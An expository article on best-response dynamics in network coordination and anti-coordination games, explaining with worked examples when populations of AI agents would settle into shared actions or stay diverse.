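# Do Best-Response Dynamics in Network Coordination and Anti-Coordination Games Predict Monoculture or Diversity Among Interacting AI Systems?

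## What are the games, and what counts as monoculture or diversity?

A network game is a mathematical model in which many agents each choose an action, and each agent's reward depends on what its neighbours in the network choose. In a coordination game, an action becomes more rewarding as more neighbours choose it, as with languages and plug sockets. In an anti-coordination game, an action becomes less rewarding as more neighbours choose it, as with roads at rush hour. Economists call the actions strategic complements in the first case and strategic substitutes in the second, and they use both models to study how people adopt conventions, technologies and routes.

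The agents can also be AI systems. An AI agent today is usually a language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text) inside software that lets it read messages, run tools and act without a person choosing each step. Such agents now share code repositories, markets and computing resources. Whether they end up acting alike depends partly on the game they are in. It may also depend on the fact that many of them can be copies of one model, which has no close parallel among people.

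### The payoff and the threshold rule

Picture the population as a graph, with a dot for each agent and a link between any two agents whose choices affect each other. Agents with a link between them are neighbours. The link between agents i and j has a weight W_ij, the same in both directions, which is larger the more the two matter to each other. Each agent i picks an action x_i, either 0 or 1. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games*, write agent i's payoff as

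u_i = d_i × Σ_j W_ij [x_i x_j (1 − r) + (1 − x_i)(1 − x_j) r]

The sum runs over the neighbours j. The square bracket is zero when i and j choose differently, so only matches count. A match on action 1 is worth 1 − r and a match on action 0 is worth r, with r between 0 and 1. The sign d_i is +1 for a coordinating agent, who gains from matches, and −1 for an anti-coordinating agent, who loses from them.

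To find out what the agent should do, let w be the total weight of its links and s the share of that weight that leads to neighbours playing 1. If the agent plays 1, the second term in the bracket vanishes and it gets d_i w (1 − r) s. If it plays 0, the first term vanishes and it gets d_i w r (1 − s). Subtract one from the other:

d_i w [(1 − r) s − r (1 − s)] = d_i w (s − r)

So a coordinating agent does better with action 1 when s is above r, and an anti-coordinating agent does better with action 1 when s is below r. This is called the threshold rule, and r is the threshold. When s = r, the two actions have equal payoffs. In *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), an agent facing such a tie keeps its current action.

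The payoffs below are for a coordinating agent with four neighbours, all links of weight 1, and r = 0.4. An anti-coordinating agent's payoffs are the negatives of these.

| Neighbours playing 1 | Payoff from action 1 | Payoff from action 0 | Coordinating agent plays | Anti-coordinating agent plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
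| 4 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the number of neighbours playing 1 rises from one to two, the coordinating agent switches to 1 and the anti-coordinating agent switches away from it. Link weights can change the number of neighbours needed for a switch. If only one neighbour plays 1 but its link has weight 3, then s is 3/6, which is above 0.4, so the coordinating agent plays 1.

A low r makes action 1 easier for coordinating agents to adopt but harder for anti-coordinating agents, because a match on 1 is then worse for them than a match on 0.

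The formula also covers coordination and anti-coordination games with more general payoffs. Suppose that action 1 yields a against a neighbour playing 1 and b against a neighbour playing 0, while action 0 yields c and e respectively. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025) defines a coordination game by a > c and e > b, and an anti-coordination game by c > a and b > e. In either case the agent follows a threshold rule, and *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) gives the threshold as (e − b)/(a − c + e − b). Setting a = 1 − r, b = c = 0 and e = r gives a threshold of r. The formula does not cover stubborn agents, for whom one action has a higher payoff whatever their neighbours do.

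For an AI example of coordination, suppose that agents send each other requests in one of two message formats, and that two agents can work together only if they use the same one. Each neighbour on a format is a reason to use it. Something like this has already happened with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data that Anthropic released in November 2024. A year later the Linux Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published servers using it, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted it. (People at those companies made the choice, not the models.)

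As an example of anti-coordination, suppose ten agents each send their work to one of two identical servers, and a server slows down as more agents use it. When five agents use each server, none gains by switching, because it would become the sixth on the other server. *A Framework for Exploring Social Interactions in Multiagent Decision-Making for Two-Queue Systems* (2026) models a similar choice between two queues, with payoffs that depend on how many agents are in each. The Minority Game is a stricter version, in which an odd number of players choose side A or side B at the same time, and those on the side with fewer players win. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had language models play this game, giving each winner +1 and each loser −1.

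Crowding can occur without anti-coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to submit jobs through a queue with limited capacity and flooded it with automatic requests, 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests produced 117 accepted jobs. The crowding hurt every agent, but an agent that held back while the others kept flooding would probably have got even fewer jobs through. If so, flooding was still its best response.

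### Equilibrium and revision

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. An equilibrium is a state in which every agent is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing its action alone. (This is a pure Nash equilibrium. In a mixed one, agents choose at random with set probabilities.) Take two linked agents with r = 1/2. If both are coordinating, the equilibria are the two states in which they choose the same action, both 0 or both 1. If both are anti-coordinating, the equilibria are the two states in which they differ. If one is coordinating and the other anti-coordinating, there is no pure equilibrium, because in every state one of them would gain by switching, as in the game of matching pennies. *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (2019) notes that populations of a single type always have an equilibrium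 because they have a potential function, a single number for the whole population that rises whenever one agent alone improves its payoff.

A consensus is a state in which all agents choose the same action. A polarised equilibrium is one in which two groups choose different actions.

These definitions don't specify how a population gets to an equilibrium. Models usually assume myopic revision, in which an agent looks at the others' current or last observed actions and switches to the best response, without considering how they will react. Agents can revise sequentially, each seeing the result of the previous change, or simultaneously, all responding to the same snapshot. Suppose two anti-coordinating agents both play 0. If they revise sequentially, one switches to 1 and the other stays at 0. If they revise simultaneously, both switch to 1 and match again. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2023),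 in *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems*, point out that the timing does not change which states are equilibria. It does affect whether the population reaches one.

Qiu and colleagues also examine the assumption that an agent's own last action doesn't affect its next choice. This assumption fails for a driver changing lanes, who takes account of the lane the car is already in. When agents count themselves among their neighbours, an anti-coordination game may have no equilibrium, and deciding whether it has one is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Language models are often given their own record, as in the experiment by Chong and colleagues, where the prompt listed each agent's past choices and payoffs next to the recent winning sides.

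### Two senses of monoculture

The word monoculture comes from farming, where a single crop covers the fields and one disease can destroy all of it. In writing about AI, the word has two meanings.

Model monoculture, the older use of the term, means that most agents run on the same model or on closely related ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition to systems that share parts, such as training data. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) uses "polyculture" for the opposite, where several different algorithms are used for one kind of decision.

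Action monoculture means that most agents choose the same action, whatever they run on. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studies something close to this by tracking whether agents' scores for a piece of code or a job applicant converge from round to round. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses "monoculture" alone to mean similarity of actions, so two papers with nearly the same title can be about different things.

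Each can occur without the other.

| | Mostly the same action | Different actions |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 18 of 30 agents in a test by Anthropic gave a new code branch the identical name | 45 agents in another Anthropic test, with identical prompts, came to specialise in different kinds of software flaw |
| Different models | Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all adopted one protocol, as the Linux Foundation reported | Pairs of different models rewarded for differing gave the same answer only 8% of the time, as Ballestero and colleagues found |

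The model is the same throughout the top row, yet both monoculture and diversity occur. The 30 agents came online at the same moment, with little to tell them apart. The 45 agents had a shared forum and a long run in which to find their own niches. Whatever lets identical agents in identical positions end up acting differently is called symmetry breaking, and a forum that agents read and write at different times may be one cause.

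The 8% comes from an experiment that covers all four combinations. Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 language models open questions, such as naming any city in the world, and measured the agreement rate, which is how often two independent answers coincide. When rewarded for matching, copies of one model agreed 72% of the time and different models 52%. When rewarded for differing, they agreed 27% and 8% of the time. Both the incentive and the shared model therefore affect agreement. Models also tend to agree when nothing rewards it, which is called baseline similarity. These rates do not carry over directly to two-action games, because agreement can fall almost to zero only when there are many possible answers, as with cities. A large population that splits evenly between two actions still has an agreement rate of 50%, and one that splits 80 to 20 has 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

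Hiring shows that the two senses can be only loosely connected outside the laboratory. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines four million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the vendor's models rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would produce. But when the researchers ran every applicant through every model, at least one model recommended each applicant. The models' recommendations varied a good deal even though the same vendor had built them all, mostly on the same games.

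### How an AI system changes what it does

When an agent revises in the theory, only its action changes. An AI system's behavior can change in three ways, some of which fit the theory better than others.

An AI system can change through its context or memory. The text it reads changes, while the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, not the link weights above) stay fixed. The agents in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) have frozen weights and keep everything they have learned in the software around the model. A language model that reads what the others did last round and then picks its next action comes closest to myopic revision, though it may not pick the action with the higher payoff.

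An agent's behavior can change through retraining, which alters the model's weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes this from changes to an agent's instructions and long-term memory. Retraining changes the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so it can change what an agent does in situations that have not yet come up. Retraining also fits badly with the idea of agents revising one at a time. If thirty agents run on one set of weights, an update changes all thirty at once.

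The operator can also replace the model. This happens often. Two of the 16 models that Ballestero and colleagues tested in November 2025 had been withdrawn before the later parts of the study. In this case, a person or company with its own payoff chooses which model to use. Operators can therefore be in their own network game, whose outcome is a model monoculture or a mix of models. Chong and colleagues suggest that a firm may gain an advantage by adopting a better model than its rivals have, and lose it once most of them run the same model. If so, choosing a model is partly an anti-coordination game.

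The theory suggests that coordinating agents should end up in action monoculture, because they benefit from matching their neighbours, and each agent that takes up an action gives its neighbours another reason to do the same. Anti-coordinating agents are worse off when they match, so they have a reason to avoid actions their neighbours have taken up, and their actions should end up diverse.

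## Why does one-at-a-time best response come to rest?

These predictions assume that the agents eventually stop switching. They always do if influence is mutual and they revise one at a time. This isn't obvious, because a switch by one agent changes its neighbours' payoffs. A neighbour may then switch in response, which may give the first agent a reason to switch back.

### The potential function

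The proof uses a potential function. For a coordination game with the payoffs above, it is

Φ = Σ W_ij [x_i x_j (1 − r) + (1 − x_i)(1 − x_j) r]

The square bracket means the same as in the payoff formula, but the sum now includes every link in the network once, so Φ is a weighted sum of the agreeing links. In an anti-coordination game the potential is −Φ, which rises as agreement falls.

When one agent, i, changes its action and the others keep theirs, the links between the other agents add the same amount to the potential as before. The links that end at i add up to i's payoff, both before and after the change. (In an anti-coordination game, the payoff and the potential both have a minus sign.) The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as i's payoff does.

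An agent switches only if it gains, so every switch raises the potential and the population can never return to a state it has left. With n agents and two actions there are only 2^n states, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the general theory of games with a potential function in 1996. Qiu and colleagues point out that this theory also explains why such a population always has an equilibrium, since no agent can gain by switching away from the state with the highest potential.

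An agent facing a tie keeps its action. Without this rule, at r = 1/2, an agent with one neighbour on each action could switch back and forth for ever without changing its payoff.

The agents don't all need the same threshold. If agent i has its own threshold r_i and links of total weight w_i, a potential for the coordination game is

Σ W_ij x_i x_j − Σ r_i w_i x_i

where the first sum runs over links and the second over agents. When i goes from 0 to 1, the first sum rises by w_i s_i, where s_i is the share of i's link weight that leads to neighbours playing 1, and the second rises by r_i w_i. The difference is w_i(s_i − r_i), which is again i's gain. Ferraioli, Goldberg and Ventre (2013), in *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games*, prove something similar for coordinating agents that each have a fixed leaning towards one action and pay a cost for departing from it.

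### A four-agent example

In a four-agent example, A, B, C and D are at the corners of a square, with links along the four sides and one along the diagonal from A to C. All links have weight 1 and r = 0.4, so a link adds 0.6 to Φ when both its agents play 1 and 0.4 when both play 0.

| Game | Switch | Actions of A, B, C, D | Agent's gain | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination, B first | Start | 1, 0, 1, 0 | | 0.6 |
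| | B to 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| | D to 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Coordination, A first | Start | 1, 0, 1, 0 | | 0.6 |
| | A to 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| | C to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Anti-coordination | Start | 0, 0, 0, 0 | | −2.0 |
| | A to 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| | C to 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

In the second run, for example, A switches from action 1 to action 0. It loses a match with C worth 0.6 and gains matches with B and D worth 0.4 each. A's payoff rises by 0.2, and the potential rises by the same amount, from 0.6 to 0.8.

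The two coordination runs start from the same state and differ only in the order in which agents move, but one ends with everyone on 1 and the other with everyone on 0. The potential is lower at all-0 than at all-1, but the population stays at all-0 because no agent can gain by switching on its own. In the anti-coordination run, A and C end up on the same action even though they are linked. If B and D had switched to 1 instead, the population would have stopped at a potential of −0.4.

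So the potential function guarantees that the population comes to rest, but not where. The proof is the same for a population that ends in consensus and for one that ends up split down the middle. The resting place need not have the highest potential, either, and that state can be very hard to find. Kun, Powers and Reyzin (2013), in *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings*, note that for anti-coordinating agents with equal links and r = 1/2, finding it is the same as solving Max-Cut, an NP-hard problem. (Max-Cut asks how to divide the agents into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest total weight.)

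With the payoffs in this example, a rising potential means that the population as a whole is better off. The total payoff in the coordination game is 2Φ, so a switch helps the agent's neighbours, taken together, as much as it helps the agent. But this doesn't always hold when agents have leanings. In an example from Ferraioli and colleagues, a central agent and one of the agents around it lean towards 0, while all the others lean towards 1. In the only equilibrium, every agent follows its own leaning, and in a large network the total cost is almost twice what it would be if the central agent chose 1.

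### How many switches it takes

The proof so far gives only a weak limit on the number of switches. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) bounds it by the number of states, which is more than a billion for 30 agents with two actions each.

When all links have the same weight, the limit on the number of switches is far lower. Suppose r = 1/2 and there are m links. Each switch then raises the number of agreeing links by at least 1 in a coordination game, or lowers it by at least 1 in an anti-coordination game. That number stays between 0 and m, so there can be at most m switches. *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (Penna and Viennot, 2016) uses this potential for coordination, and Kun and colleagues give the same argument for anti-coordination.

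Qiu and colleagues extend the result to anti-coordinating agents that each have their own threshold. Their potential has the opposite sign, so it falls with every switch. It is the number of links between agents taking the same action, plus the sum, over all agents, of the number of opposing neighbours each needs to justify its current action. In a network with m links, the first count is at most m. The second is at most 2m, because no agent's number is larger than its number of links, and each link has two ends. The potential therefore lies between 0 and 3m, and each switch lowers it by at least 1, so there can be at most 3m switches. A network of ten thousand agents with twenty links each has 100,000 links, so the agents make at most 300,000 switches, or 30 each on average.

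These limits depend on the links having equal or similar weights. If the weights are very unequal, the potential may have an enormous range while some switches raise it only slightly. A switch by an agent with heavy links can also change the best responses of many agents with light links, which then have to settle again.

Michel and Scott (2023), in *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, build a network in which this happens repeatedly. It has layers of eight agents, and no agent has more than four links. Each full sequence of switches in one layer sets off three full sequences in the layer below, so each added layer makes the process about three times as long. With 20 layers, the network has 164 agents and 263 links, and by their construction the agents make about 21 billion switches before they stop. With equal weights and r = 1/2, the limit would be 263 switches.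 A different order wouldn't shorten the process, because at each point only one agent can gain by switching.

Two links in each layer of this network have negative weights, so the agents they connect want to match, and the game isn't purely anti-coordination. But *Stabilization Time in Weighted Minority Processes* (2019) also finds exponentially many switches for anti-coordinating agents with weighted links, even when the agents switch in the most favourable order.

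This probably shouldn't worry anyone who runs a population of AI agents much. In the 164-agent network, the heaviest link has about 1.8 × 10^19 times the weight of the lightest, and it's hard to think of AI agents whose neighbours differ that much in importance. If the weights are modest whole numbers, the number of switches stays modest too, because at r = 1/2 each switch gains at least 1 and the total gain can't exceed the total weight of the links.

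Small random changes to the weights also eliminate most of the very long paths. *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (2019) proves that, with high probability, the agents in any network with such weights stop within φ n^O(√log n) switches, where φ increases as the weights become less random. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n, but much more slowly than 2^n. *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta, 2018) gives a similar bound for coordination games, and a better one, a fixed power of n, when every agent is linked to every other.

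The number of links and actions also matters. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) reports that in Max-Cut, whatever the weights, the number of switches is at most proportional to n² when no agent has more than three links, but exponentially long paths can occur with four. The paper's own result concerns agents in a line, each with at most two neighbours. The n² limit holds there with two actions, but with five actions and freely chosen payoffs for each pair of actions, a line of 41 agents can need 8,388,601 switches. AI agents often have far more than two options, so this result may be more relevant to them than the examples with extreme weights, although its payoffs are just as contrived.

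Slow settling can have more ordinary causes. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) studies a related game in which agents choose an effort level between 0 and 1, and do less when their neighbours do more. Sometimes one part of the network nearly settles while agents next to it are inactive, and those agents unsettle it when they become active late.

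### When influence runs one way

The proof relies on each link having the same weight in both directions. If j's action matters to i but i's doesn't matter to j, j can switch for its own benefit and make i worse off by more than j gains. The sum over all links then no longer rises with every switch.

One-at-a-time best response still comes to rest under some kinds of unequal influence. Suppose agents with jobs of different sizes share two identical servers, and each agent wants the server where the others' jobs add up to less. A large job slows a small one more than the small job slows it. But multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change its choices. If we multiply each agent's payoffs by the size of its own job, the weight of the link between two agents becomes the product of their job sizes. That weight is the same in both directions, so the potential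 function works again.

No rescaling can help if influence runs in one direction around a triangle. Let A observe B, B observe C, and C observe A, and let each want to differ from the agent it observes. In a pure equilibrium, the action would have to change at each of the three steps around the triangle. With only two actions, three changes would require A to differ from itself, so no pure equilibrium exists, as Kun and colleagues point out. Starting from A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0, only C wants to switch. After it does, only B wants to switch, then only A, then C again, and the population returns to its starting state after six switches. Kun and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists in a one-way network of this kind is NP-hard.

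If influence in the triangle is mutual and r = 1/2, the agents do come to rest, with two choosing the same action and the third choosing the other. Each of the matching two differs from one neighbour and agrees with the other, so neither would gain by switching.

Coordination games with two actions still have an equilibrium when influence is one-way, because they are supermodular. A game is supermodular if its actions can be ordered from low to high and an agent's gain from moving higher never falls when others move higher. Here 1 is higher than 0, and a coordinating agent's gain from choosing 1 is w(s − r), which rises with s. This holds whether or not the neighbours respond to the agent.

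One way to find an equilibrium among coordinating agents is to start with everyone on 0 and let any agent that prefers 1 switch to it. Each switch makes 1 more attractive to the others and never gives an earlier switcher a reason to go back, so after at most n switches, where n is the number of agents, nobody wants to move. Ferraioli and colleagues use this method for their game. The method fails for anti-coordinating agents because each switch to 1 makes 1 less attractive to the agents already on it.

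A similar argument works from any starting state. Suppose agents first switch only from 0 to 1 until nobody else wants to, and then only from 1 to 0. In the second stage 1 becomes steadily less attractive, so nobody at 0 wants to switch to 1, and the process takes at most 2n switches whatever the weights. Coordinating agents therefore always have a short path to an equilibrium if they switch in the right order. Anti-coordinating agents may not. *Stabilization Time in Minority Processes* (2019) shows that, even with links of equal weight, the best order can take a number of switches that grows faster than the number of agents.

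When influence isn't mutual, though, coordinating agents may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose each agent in the one-way triangle now wants to match the one it observes. Both consensus states are equilibria. But if A starts on 1 and the others on 0, and the agents repeatedly revise in the order C, A, B, they cycle forever. C copies A's 1, A copies B's 0, B copies C's 1, and three more switches return the population to its starting state. If A had revised first, it would have switched to 0 and all three would have agreed. A random order eventually breaks this cycle, but a fixed order may not.

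The guarantee of an equilibrium also applies only to actions with an order. Three message formats, for example, have no natural order from low to high. *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (2016) describes a one-way coordination game in which agents have different options and no equilibrium exists. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (2019) describes a game in which all agents have the same options, so consensus is an equilibrium, but from one starting state the population can never reach any equilibrium, even if groups of agents switch together.

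The proof also fails when linked agents switch at the same moment. It fails in populations that mix coordinating and anti-coordinating agents, because on a link between the two kinds, one agent gains what the other loses. And it fails if anti-coordinating agents count their own last action among those to avoid. An agent that avoids only its own last action will switch at every turn. In larger networks of such agents, Qiu and colleagues note, the population can go through exponentially many states before it repeats one. A language model that reads its own record and avoids its last action might behave like this.

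### Which AI systems have mutual influence?

Agents that share a resource usually influence each other. For example, two agents that use the same server slow each other down. Message formats also create mutual influence when agents send requests in both directions and a mismatch stops both from working. In these cases, the theory predicts that agents taking turns will eventually stop switching, provided that each agent switches only if doing so leaves it better off.

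In a pipeline, one agent might write a plan, a second write code from it, and a third review the code. If the reviewer can't send anything back, the agents come to rest whether they are coordinating or anti-coordinating. Proving this doesn't require a potential function. The planner has nobody to respond to, so it settles on its first turn. The coder then responds to a fixed plan, and the reviewer to fixed code. If the reviewer's comments go back to the planner, there is a loop, and whether the agents settle depends on what each one is trying to match or avoid.

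Influence in a shared forum can be mutual or one-way. Agents that keep reading and posting influence each other. But an agent that posts its choice and finishes its task influences later agents without being able to respond to their choices, so the forum works more like a pipeline.

Whether the agents come to rest also depends on what they can see. Suppose three agents are looking for software flaws in two directories. Their payoffs are mutual, because they all lose if they duplicate each other's work. To save on reading, each agent sees the log of only one other, in a ring, and moves if that agent is in the same directory. This is the one-way triangle, so they keep moving for as long as they run. If each agent read both of the other logs, they would come to rest, as long as an agent that shares a directory with only one of the others stays where it is.

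## When do coordinating agents reach consensus, and when do they stay split?

Both coordination runs in the four-agent example ended in consensus. But coordinating agents can also stop switching while still split, if each has enough neighbours making the same choice as it does. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) worked out how many neighbours are enough.

Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its links inside the group. A split is an equilibrium exactly when the group playing 1 is r-cohesive and the group playing 0 is (1 − r)-cohesive.

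This follows from the threshold rule. An agent on action 1 stays there if at least a share r of its links lead to other agents on 1. So everyone on 1 stays if that group is r-cohesive, and someone leaves if it isn't. An agent on action 0 stays if at most a share r of its links lead to agents on 1, which means that at least a share 1 − r lead to agents on 0.

Each member must meet the condition, so a group can fail it because of one loosely attached agent, even if its members have many internal links on average.

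### Two groups of four

Suppose agents A, B, C and D are all linked to each other and play 1, while E, F, G and H are all linked to each other and play 0. One more link joins D and E. All links have weight 1. D and E each have three of their four links inside their own group, and the other six agents have all their links inside theirs. Both groups are therefore 3/4-cohesive.

At r = 0.5, each group needs a cohesion of 0.5, so the split survives. At r = 0.3, the group on 1 needs only 0.3 but the group on 0 needs 0.7. Both have 0.75, so the split survives again. At r = 0.2, the group on 0 needs 0.8 and doesn't have it. E switches, and the rest of its group follows:

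| Agent switching to 1 | Share of its neighbours on 1 | Payoff from 0 | Payoff from 1 | Potential after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 6.0 |
| E | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| F | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| G | 2/3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| H | 3/3 | 0 | 2.4 | 10.4 |

F, G and H could switch in any order, but only after E switched. D never gains by switching to 0, because three quarters of its neighbours play 1.

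The split in this network survives for any r from 0.25 to 0.75, so it can survive even when one action is much better for everybody. At r = 0.3, a match on 1 is worth more than twice as much as a match on 0. If the whole group on 0 switched together, F's payoff would rise from 0.9 to 2.1. But if E switched alone, its payoff would fall from 0.9 to 0.7, and if F switched alone, its payoff would fall from 0.9 to 0.

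*Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) states the condition in terms of how much more a match on one action is worth than a match on the other. In this network, the split breaks up only if a match on 1 is worth more than three times as much as a match on 0.

### Splits and communities

At r = 1/2, the potential of a coordination game is half the number of agreeing links, so a split is an equilibrium if no agent can reduce the number of links between the groups by switching groups. *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs* (McAlister, 2026) describes such an equilibrium as a local version of the minimum cut, the division of a network into a fixed number of groups with the fewest links between them.

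This connects coordination games to community detection, the search for groups in a network that have many links inside and few between them. One common method looks for the division with the highest modularity, a score that compares the number of links inside each group with the number expected by chance. McAlister finds that many of these divisions are also equilibria, but some aren't. A split can also be an equilibrium when dividing the network doesn't raise modularity. For example, four agents linked in a square, with no diagonals, can stay split into two neighbouring pairs because every agent faces a tie.

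An operator with a log of which agents message each other could therefore use community detection to look for where a split might settle, but would still have to check the division against Morris's condition.

McAlister's model also allows more than two actions, which makes splits easier to sustain. If matches on every action are worth the same, an agent keeps its current action as long as no other action is more common among its neighbours. For example, an agent might have five neighbours, two using its own message format and the other three each using a different one. Only 40% of its links are inside its group, but switching would reduce its matches from two to one.

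### Networks in which no split can last

*Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010) notes that consensus is the only kind of equilibrium when every agent has an equal link to every other and all agents have the same threshold. Suppose k agents play 1 and the rest play 0. An agent playing 0 sees k others playing 1, while an agent playing 1 sees only k − 1. The agent playing 0 has more reason to play 1 than the agent already playing it, so at least one of them gains by switching. Agents that all read and answer each other on one shared forum may be close to this case.

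Other networks can rule out splits with far fewer links. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* that a coordination game has no split equilibrium exactly when its network is indecomposable. A network is indecomposable if every way of dividing the agents into two groups leaves at least one agent with too few links on its own side. The result also covers one-way influence and agents with different thresholds.

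In an indecomposable network, agents can reach consensus from any starting state with no more switches than there are agents. If the agents revise one at a time at random moments, they reach consensus with probability 1.

Checking every division can take a lot of work, since 30 agents can be divided in more than 500 million ways. For very small populations, of up to seven agents, *Insights into the Structured Coordination Game with Neutral Options through Simulation* (2024) lists all the equilibria.

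In one network that Arditti and colleagues study, seven numbered agents cannot stay split when r = 1/2. Agent 2 responds only to agent 1, and each later agent has three links, at least two of which lead to lower-numbered agents. If the agents disagree, the lowest-numbered agent whose action differs from agent 1's gains by switching, because its lower-numbered neighbours all act like agent 1 and make up most of its links.

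A population of AI agents might have this structure if each new agent mostly copied agents that were already running.

### Built-in preferences

An agent may prefer one action for reasons that have nothing to do with its neighbours. An operator's instructions might favour one message format, or the model might have seen that format more often in training. Suppose such an agent gets an extra payoff b whenever it plays 1. Its gain from playing 1 rather than 0 is then

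w(s − r) + b = w[s − (r − b/w)]

So the preference effectively lowers the threshold from r to r − b/w. Arditti and colleagues derive the same kind of shift, with the preference measured on a different scale. The shift is larger for agents with fewer links, because they have less to lose by disagreeing with their neighbours.

In the network with two groups of four, let r = 0.5 and give every agent a preference for action 1 worth b = 1.2. E has four links, so its threshold falls to 0.5 − 1.2/4 = 0.2. The thresholds of F, G and H fall to 0.5 − 1.2/3 = 0.1. A quarter of E's neighbours play 1, so E switches, and the others follow.

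If only E has the preference, E still switches but the others don't. F stays on 0 because only a third of its neighbours now play 1 and its threshold is still 0.5. The population settles with five agents on 1 and three on 0, so one agent's preference moves the boundary of the split but doesn't remove it.

If b is larger than rw, the threshold falls below zero and the agent becomes stubborn about 1. With no stubborn agents, both consensus states are equilibria. If some agents are stubborn about 1 and none about 0, the only consensus equilibrium is everyone playing 1. If some agents are stubborn about 1 and others about 0, the population can't reach a lasting consensus, however much the other agents gain from matching.

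A single agent can have a lot of influence in an indecomposable network. In the seven-agent network, if agent 1's preference is strong enough to outweigh all three of its neighbours, agent 1 becomes stubborn and the other six eventually follow it. If that preference keeps switching between the two actions, it can keep moving the whole population between the two consensus states forever. This could be a problem for an operator whose agents all directly or indirectly follow one agent whose instructions someone else can change.

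Cohesive groups are less affected by what outsiders do. In their paper on mixed populations, Arditti and colleagues show that if the coordinating agents form an r-cohesive group, there is an equilibrium in which they all play 1, even though everyone else is anti-coordinating. Each coordinating agent has enough neighbours playing 1 inside the group to make 1 a best response whatever outsiders choose. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2025) extends this to networks where an agent wants to match some neighbours and differ from others, and gives conditions under which a cohesive group either agrees or splits into two opposed camps, and stays that way.

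### When agents have opinions as well as actions

Language-model agents often discuss a choice before they make it, so they can respond to their neighbours' opinions as well as their actions. Liang and colleagues study agents with both actions and opinions, using a model that *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (Aghbolagh, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced for coordinating agents.

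Actions in this model are −1 or +1 instead of 0 or 1. An opinion is a number from −1 to 1 whose sign indicates the action the agent prefers. Agents gain from matching their neighbours' actions, holding opinions close to their neighbours', and acting in line with their own opinions. Two weights between 0 and 1, β on opinions and λ on actions, determine the balance among these gains.

Suppose matches on the two actions are worth the same, and agents hear opinions from the same neighbours whose actions they see. An agent that revises then works out

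2β(1 − λ) × (neighbours' average opinion) + (1 − β) × (neighbours' average action)

The agent plays +1 if the result is positive and −1 if negative. Its new opinion is (1 − λ) times its neighbours' average opinion plus λ times its new action.

Opinions can end a split that would last if only actions mattered. Suppose the two groups of four start as before, with A to D playing +1 and E to H playing −1. The first group is fully convinced, with opinions of 1, and the second is barely convinced, with opinions of −0.05. With β = 0.8 and λ = 0.2, opinions matter much more than actions.

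If E revises first, its neighbours' average opinion is (1 − 0.15)/4 = 0.2125 and their average action is −0.5. The result is 1.28 × 0.2125 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.172, which is positive, so E switches to +1 and its opinion rises to 0.37. F revises next and also switches, though its result is only just positive at 0.049. G and H then switch too.

If F, G and H revise before E, they respond mostly to each other, and their opinions harden to about −0.24, −0.29 and −0.35. E's revision then gives −0.06, and the split survives. So the order of revision matters in this model too, as Aghbolagh and colleagues point out.

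They also prove that a split survives, whatever the order in which agents update and however weak the opinions on either side, if every agent has more than a certain share of its link weight inside its group. Liang and colleagues note that this share is never below one half, so the condition is at least as demanding as Morris's at r = 1/2. D and E have 75%, which is enough when β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, where the threshold is about 64%, but not when β = 0.8 and λ = 0.2, where it is about 88%.

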